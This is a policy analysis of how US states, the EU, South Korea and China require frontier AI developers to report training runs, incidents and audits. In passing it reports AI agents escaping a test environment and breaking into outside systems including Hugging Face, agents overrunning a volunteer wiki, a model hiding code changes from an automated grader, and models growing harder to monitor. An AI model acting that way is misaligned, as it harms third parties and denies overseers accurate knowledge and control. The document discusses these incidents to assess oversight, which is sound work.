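A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the state doesn't approve the auditor, and the developer never has to change firms, so an auditor that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has brought in a few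 such specialists might qualify.

The audit covers section 10 of the law, which deals with frameworks, public reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so on a strict reading the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. The drafters may have intended a wider audit, because section 17 lets developers follow a federal law instead, but only if that law's audits cover incident reporting. An auditor will probably look at some incident records anyway, since each framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents.

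The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of documents it published with redactions. The law doesn't mention training logs, transcripts or unreleased models. Whether the auditor sees them will depend largely on what the developer promises in its framework. If the framework requires staff to halt an evaluation after a certain kind of security alert, the auditor needs the alert logs to check that they did. If the developer promises only "appropriate" monitoring, it can argue that the logs are unnecessary. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with and gives the auditor less reason to look at anything sensitive. The developer may also restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

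The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

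Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. This is a serious weakness, because the developer makes the redactions and the state has no routine way to check them. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps in a lawsuit.

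A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The developer doesn't have to fix the problem or delay a release, and the auditor doesn't have to alert the state. The attorney general could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit against a developer that broke its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, whether the developer broke its framework or skipped the audit. An auditor's criticism of a practice that is unwise but consistent with the framework would have no legal effect.

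### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of auditors.

AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates the registry. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier above the registry, in which the state designates organisations that meet its criteria.

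Neither of California's new AI laws requires a developer to obtain an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that they do. A company may still want an audit, because under one of the laws it can help reduce the company's liability if its AI causes harm.

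California's rules on auditor independence are stricter than Illinois's. An auditor must turn down a job if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. An engineer who left a developer's safety team 13 months ago could therefore audit that team, unless the engineer had another conflicting interest, such as shares in the company. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help anyone investigating an audit that missed something.

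The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and urged Congress to adopt national requirements based on what models can do.

### Is a report without an audit only the company's word?

Bauer-Kahan argued for AB 1405 by saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". Even without an audit, though, a report is somewhat more than the company's word. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an attorney general investigating one can look for evidence that contradicts it. Employees know what happened and may speak up. Outsiders can sometimes compare a report with traces a model left on other people's computers. A company that signs a false report takes a bigger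 risk than one that publishes a misleading blog post about something the law doesn't cover.

These checks work only if somebody notices the falsehood. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of discovery is one in 20. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $50,000. If a yearly audit raised the chance to one in two, that maximum would rise to $500,000, still less than 0.1% of a large developer's annual revenue. An audit therefore has to deter lying mainly through its effect on customers, investors and staff, so it matters how much of the report the public can read.

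*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for a middle position in which the state trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report presents SB 53 as an example of this approach. The law does rely on companies in this way, but the report overstates how far it provides for verification. SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a model and no routine access to unredacted documents. The report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

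Auditors could compare a developer's training-compute figure with its hardware records, or establish whether staff followed the procedure for a security alert. Claims about how often a model misbehaves are much harder to check. Anthropic estimated that Claude Opus 5 attempted certain unauthorised actions in fewer than 100 of every million monitored completions. If the true rate were 100 per million, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen completions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attempt. Few auditors will do that by hand, so they will rely on software to select suspicious cases. If the developer supplies that software, the auditor may miss the same things the developer missed.

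Cost is the weakest objection to audits in Illinois, because the requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and even a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of a year's revenue. Duplication is a more serious problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks. If several states added audits with different scopes, a developer could spend much of the year showing similar documents to different auditors. Illinois will accept an equivalent federal regime in place of its own, but its law has no such provision for another state's audit. Congress has yet to pass any of the proposals for federal audits, as the lawyer Jonathan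 Tam noted in November.

The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, but it is an objection to letting the developer choose the auditor. The state could choose the auditor and bill the developer. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so they have a way to collect the money, though neither uses it to hire auditors.

Auditors would be scarce even if the state chose them. People who understand how frontier models are trained and tested have often worked for a developer, and developers keep hiring more of them. The field is small. By the time the Carnegie report was published, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. These moves don't make their work unsound. But independence rules that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer could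 leave very few people able to do the job, while rules loose enough to fill every post might often let auditors review their former colleagues.

### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit also finds problems late. If a company ignored an alert in June, its auditor might not find out until the following spring. An evaluator working inside the company could raise the matter the same day, if the company let them see the alert.

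Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to admit embedded outside evaluators. Unless a pledge provides otherwise, the company still decides which evaluators to invite, what they may examine and whether they may publish their criticisms. METR and Redwood worked under such limits when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

California may take some of these decisions away from the companies. On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that, according to Mondaq, brought forward some of the deadlines for SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year. The order also contemplates placing state-designated verification organisations on site at frontier AI companies. An evaluator with the state's backing could push for access that an invited evaluator could only request. The state would still have to settle what happens when the evaluator sees something alarming that isn't a critical safety incident,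 since confidentiality rules could stop the evaluator from telling officials.

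## What the European Union and other jurisdictions require

Unlike the three American state laws, the European Union's AI Act makes a developer announce a training run, at least for models that the developer means to sell in Europe. The requirement starts at a tenth of California's compute threshold. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026, through its AI Office.

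The act gives officials much more information than the American laws do, but most of it is not made public. Lawyers and the Commission also disagree about whether the act applies to a model that is still in testing, the stage when many of the 2026 incidents happened.

### Notice of a large training run

Article 51 of the act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

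Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then tell the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The page shows no changes to this article from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

The hypothetical model described earlier used 9 × 10^25 operations in about 105 days of pretraining. It would pass 10^25 on the twelfth day. A developer that waited until then would have to notify the Commission by about day 26, with eleven weeks of pretraining still to go. But the developer would have known the total long before. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the act's explanation that companies allocate computing power before training starts. On that reasoning, the notice could fall due before the run begins.

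The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which requires a compute figure but no information about the model's behaviour. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk itself, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its group of independent experts.

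The public does not see the notice, but the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. A reader could learn from that list that a model is in the EU's top category, but not whether it has crossed California's higher threshold.

These duties mostly do not apply to companies that fine-tune another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such companies count as providers, the act's word for developers, only if they use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The hypothetical model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train, so another company could use 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the systemic-risk threshold, to change its behaviour without becoming its provider.

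### The technical file and the training summary

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write a technical file and keep it current. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists training compute, training time and energy use among the contents required by Annex XI of the act. The file must also state the number of parameters, the origin of the data and the main design choices in training. Developers of systemic-risk models must add a description of their evaluations and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

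This is most of what OpenAI left out of its card for GPT-6 Astra. For a model on sale in the EU, the company should have the figures in a file, which the AI Office can request but the public can't. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the developer has to send the file only if the office asks for it. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials the right to request such a file.

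The provider must give companies that build products on its model a separate, less detailed set of information. Only the summary of training content is public. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 reports sizes in broad bands, which shows how little a developer can disclose and still complete the form.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling the model there. The representative keeps copies of the documentation and deals with the AI Office, so the office can question someone who is subject to EU law.

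### What the Code of Practice adds

*Article 55* applies only to systemic-risk models. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft and intrusion, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's "development". They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article doesn't define "undue delay" or specify what an evaluation should contain.

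The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company that signs and follows it is complying with the act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way.

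The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

Signatories to the Code write a framework for managing systemic risk, much as California requires, and give it to the AI Office. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must also send the office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report, which resembles a system card written for a regulator, analyses the model's risks and describes their safeguards. OpenAI's finding that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought would belong in such a report, because it is relevant to whether the company could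 notice a loss of control. Under the Code, the public gets a summary of the framework or the model report only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

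The breach category is the main difference from California, where companies generally don't have to report an intrusion that injures nobody. If the Hugging Face attack counts as a serious breach, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it, ten days less than California allows for incidents that are reportable there. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly before either date, so the deadline would have made little difference, but it matters more for break-ins that companies don't publicize.

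Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. Agents that take over a volunteer's wiki have plainly done something wrong, but a company could argue that this is vandalism and not a serious breach. A failed attempt to guess a password would probably not count as a serious incident.

The Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Signatories are therefore supposed to track incidents while staff use a model internally. But the model report is not due until release, and the Code has no equivalent of California's quarterly summary of risks from internal use. A company could therefore use a model internally for nine months before the AI Office received a report on it, unless there was a serious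 incident or the office asked for one.

| Item | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of passing 10^25 operations | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will | AI Office; the public sees only the list of models |
| Technical file: compute, training time, energy, data, design | Kept current | AI Office, if it asks; otherwise nobody outside |
| Information for companies building on the model | When they need it for their products | Those companies, and the AI Office if it asks |
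| Summary of training content | Release | Public |
| Framework (Code) | Before release | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Model report (Code) | Before release | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Serious-incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Alarming behaviour in training that harms nobody | No separate deadline | Nobody, until a model report or a request covers it |

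### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a developer trains a model in San Francisco with 10^26 operations, lets its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and never offers it to anyone in Europe. This is plausible, as OpenAI's research prototype in the Hugging Face attack showed.

The plainest reading is that the EU AI Act doesn't cover this model, because nobody is selling it. The act's rules bind companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that two articles exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the act "product legislation" in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

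The case for coverage starts with recital 97, an explanatory passage before the articles. It exempts a company's own model when used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) draws on the same recital. Supporters can add that Article 55 mentions risks from development, and that Article 52 requires notice of a threshold the model hasn't reached yet. Neither provision would make much sense if duties began only at release.

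These arguments show that the act covers the period before release for a model that the developer will eventually sell, but they are weaker for a model it will never sell. A recital helps judges interpret an article but can't create a duty that the articles leave out, and "development" in Article 55 can mean the development of a product. The developer in San Francisco would have a good chance of winning in court.

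The developer's position gets worse if it has an office in Dublin. The act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and under recital 97 a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. An internal coding agent that Irish staff use every day might be such a system. A developer could avoid the problem by cutting off its European employees' access, but that would not protect anyone from the model.

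An unnamed official told Euronews that the European Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, responded that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that somebody had put into service. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, also believe the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, and want to close that gap. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees and says the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market.

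Scannell's reading of "put into service" is more convincing, because an agent that breaks into a French company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission's view is better supported when the developer later sells the model in Europe, since the escape can then count under the act as part of that model's development. But nobody outside the company can tell during training whether it will sell the model there, and the company may not have decided.

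Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, the AI Office will learn about a San Francisco developer's purely internal model only after the model has got out and affected somebody in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation.

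The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

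The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. For AI systems, the act lets a company ignore a simple request, but the company risks a fine if it answers falsely. The requests to model developers rest on a different article, and Mondaq describes them as legally binding. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, so nobody has tested whether they had to.

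In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the steps it reported were requests for information, which can come before a formal investigation. The office had found the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient.

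By then, OpenAI had already missed at least one required report. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that the company did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The admission also shows that the Commission considers an escape from testing reportable under the act. The Commission did not explain how it would have learned of the incident if the news had not come out.

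On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That question covers nearly the same subject as the most important disclosure in the latest system cards, and the Commission may learn more from the answers than from the cards.

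Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the questions were necessary because, although the companies had filed incident reports, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had a legal right to incident reports, but it was still in much the same position as the members of Congress who were asking OpenAI for a count.

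Part of the trouble is that the AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the US government had kept largely inside the country. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the means to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

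People outside the companies have few ways to report problems. The AI Office opened a complaints tool in August, but it excludes complaints about the duties of model developers. Another channel accepts those complaints, but only from companies that build products on the model. A volunteer who found AI agents throughout a wiki could use neither. Insiders can report anonymously through a separate tool.

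If the answers don't satisfy the office, it can test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts how well restrictions would work, because a developer can reply that it has shut that model down and now uses another. Withdrawal would also have no effect on a model that was never on sale. Fines would still penalise the developer, but only if the act covers the model.

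### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole lifecycle, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A decree sets the threshold and adds further conditions, so compute alone doesn't determine whether a model is covered. The act does not require developers to give notice when a training run begins. It applies to foreign companies only when their activity affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it seems to exclude the model in San Francisco. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

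China's filing rules apply when a company releases a service to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, the company applies to the internet regulator before launch and describes its training data, its blocked keywords and the results of test questions, many of which check for forbidden political content. Officials can later demand an explanation of the data and the algorithm. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not the files. The measures don't cover generative AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a developer there can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under them.

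## Why the United States has no general federal duty

For about a year, American developers of the largest models had a federal duty to report on their training. President Joe Biden created the duty through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since then the federal government has only asked developers for such information, and Congress has passed no law requiring it.

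### The duty that briefly existed

Under Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later chose. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

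A company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It also had to state who held the model's parameters and how they guarded them. Finally, it had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. At first these tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, use tools to influence events, or copy itself. Because companies had to report planned training, officials could learn of a large run before it began, which no state law now guarantees.

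Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to build. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is far too small to qualify, but a developer that used it for a run of more than 10^26 operations would still have had to report the run.

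The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet military needs. This is an awkward basis for a safety rule, so when the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024), it had to justify its safety questions partly by the risk that an unreliable model could cause accidents in defence work.

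The department had already sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. Under the proposal, which followed in September, a company would email the department every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months of the notice's due date. The department would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop.

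The proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training but didn't specify whether to add together the compute used in each stage. Its coverage of the hypothetical model described earlier, which passes 10^26 only if both stages count, would therefore also have been open to dispute.

The rule would have let officials ask about alarming behaviour. Their questions had to cover red-team results and could cover any other information on a model's safety and reliability. But a company's quarterly notice had to mention only training runs and computing clusters, so the company could have waited to disclose such behaviour until officials asked. If the rule had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's notice for the second quarter would have been due on July 15. Even if officials had asked that day about unauthorised behaviour in May and June, OpenAI could have waited until August 14 to answer,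 a month after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

The Biden administration left office without making the rule final, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. So the revocation ended the instruction to collect reports before any regular reporting had begun. Three days later Trump signed another order telling his advisers to look for actions taken under the revoked order that obstructed the new policy, as National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports. He did not need Congress for either order, and a later president could restore the duty the same way, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

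In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which restored part of the old arrangement on a voluntary basis. Developers can submit their most advanced models for classified government review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing or clearance. An earlier draft reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled it in May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, and the final version allows 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A review 30 days before release comes too late to alert officials to the start of a training run, and it doesn't cover models that a company never releases.

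### SB 1047 and the Hugging Face claim

California came close to imposing a broader duty in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Mission Local reports that eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

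Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, and it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

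SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, up from the 72 hours in SB 1047 for reports to the attorney general. It also raised the damage threshold for a serious risk from at least $500 million to more than $1 billion.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text offers good support for his claim but leaves room for argument. Inside Global Tech summarises the bill's definition of a reportable incident as one that "demonstrably" increases the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a way that a user did not request. OpenAI had asked its models to hack but not to leave the test environment, so this part of the definition fits.

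It is harder to say whether the break-in increased the risk of a critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), that term meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused in particular ways. One was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a term that barely fits a site that hosts AI models. Another was conduct with limited human oversight that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company's production systems comes much closer to fitting that description.

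The damage fell far short of $500 million, but SB 1047 required only a greater risk of such damage. OpenAI could still have replied that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. Wiener is probably right, though a court might have taken years to confirm it, because the bill did not require anyone to have been hurt, as most of SB 53's definition does.

A report on the July attack would have helped the state very little. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so its 72-hour deadline would have been July 23, two days after it told the public. The bill could have made more difference in May. Agents had reached the internet without permission by May 26, and if that counted as an incident, OpenAI should have told the attorney general around the end of the month, six weeks before the break-in. But it is harder to argue that this earlier behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of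 mass casualties. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, puts more weight on the lost audits and on the bill's obligation to prevent a loss of control.

### What general law reaches

Even without a law on AI incidents, developers have to obey the laws that apply to other companies. Merken and Scarcella describe three such laws that can force a disclosure or punish a misleading one.

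Securities law, which protects investors, gives a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to its investors. The company must disclose what happened, when, how far it extended and how it is likely to affect the business. The four days can begin well after the company discovers the incident. The rule doesn't apply to a developer whose shares are not publicly traded.

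All 50 states also require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The details differ between states, and there is no comprehensive federal breach-notification law, though some federal statutes cover industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws would generally not require a notice if an AI agent broke into a server and copied only software.

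Consumer-protection law is the broadest of the three. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product, for instance by hiding a known weakness or making false claims about its safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The investigation may reveal a great deal about past incidents, but it doesn't create a standing duty to report future ones.

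All three can miss behaviour like Claude's concealment of code changes from an automated grader, which Anthropic chose to disclose. If a developer with publicly traded shares saw the same thing in training and kept quiet, it would have no cybersecurity incident to assess, because nobody had broken into a computer system. The state breach laws wouldn't apply, because the behaviour exposed no personal information. The FTC would have no false statement to pursue, because the company had not sold the model or made any claim about how it behaved towards graders.

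Once the model was on sale, concealing the training result might count as deception if the developer advertised the model as honest about its own work. The developer would be much safer if its advertising did not mention honesty, so consumer law gives a cautious company a reason to describe its models vaguely.

If a model does something that would be a crime, prosecutors could also argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed it. But they would first need to learn of the event.

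### Arguments against a federal duty

Developers and their trade associations make most of the arguments against a duty, with support from the Trump administration and, in 2024, from some Democrats. Several of these arguments apply much more to public disclosure than to confidential reports.

Trade secrets are an example, and xAI raised them when it sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on training-data summaries. The Commerce Department's proposal would have avoided the problem by keeping reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. But outsiders would have learned almost nothing from the reports and would have had to trust officials to act on them.

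Confidential files can also leak, as the business groups that opposed SB 53 warned. The Commerce Department conceded that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The concern is strongest for the part of the 2023 duty that covered how companies guard their models' parameters, since a thief could use those details directly. A start date, a compute figure or an account of a model deceiving its monitors would be much less useful. Lawmakers could require companies to report on training and behaviour, but have officials inspect the security plans on company premises.

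The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak, and xAI's lawsuit also relies on it. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). American courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as those on food labels and in company accounts. A duty to report how many operations a training run used should therefore be fairly safe from challenge. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model might cause a catastrophe would be easier to attack, because experts disagree about that risk.

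Industry groups also object to the cost. The Commerce Department estimated that complying with its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all well resourced. The estimate may be too low, and it excludes the monitoring that a duty to report behaviour would need, but a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can afford the paperwork.

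The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave a much larger figure. He estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is weak evidence of what one federal reporting duty would cost. A single federal duty that replaced several state ones might even reduce paperwork.

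Ferguson's concern about cost is that large companies may use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Audits or licences could have that effect, but a reporting duty limited to the largest training runs would mostly burden the large companies themselves.

Newsom argued in his veto message that the evidence was too weak, writing that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", according to Legal Dive. In 2024 this was a respectable reason to wait, since the dangers that Wiener described had mostly not occurred. It became weaker in 2026, when agents broke into other companies' systems, and Wiener now says that the critics who called his warnings science fiction were wrong. The argument was also partly circular from the start, because developers hold much of the evidence and only a reporting duty would oblige them to share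 it.

The Reason Foundation's narrower version of the objection, that nobody yet agrees on how to measure dangerous behaviour, still holds. That uncertainty is a reason to start with a short list of reportable events and revise it, but it does not justify leaving a government unable to learn that a very large training run has begun.

Trump relies most on competition with China. Requiring approval before training or release could delay American companies by weeks, which explains why the length of the review period mattered in the June order. A notice causes no such delay, because the company can keep training after sending it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's position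 in the race. In 2024, the Commerce Department had used competition as an argument for reporting, because it wanted to know what American companies were building so that the government could decide whether their industry needed help.

### The attempt to override state laws

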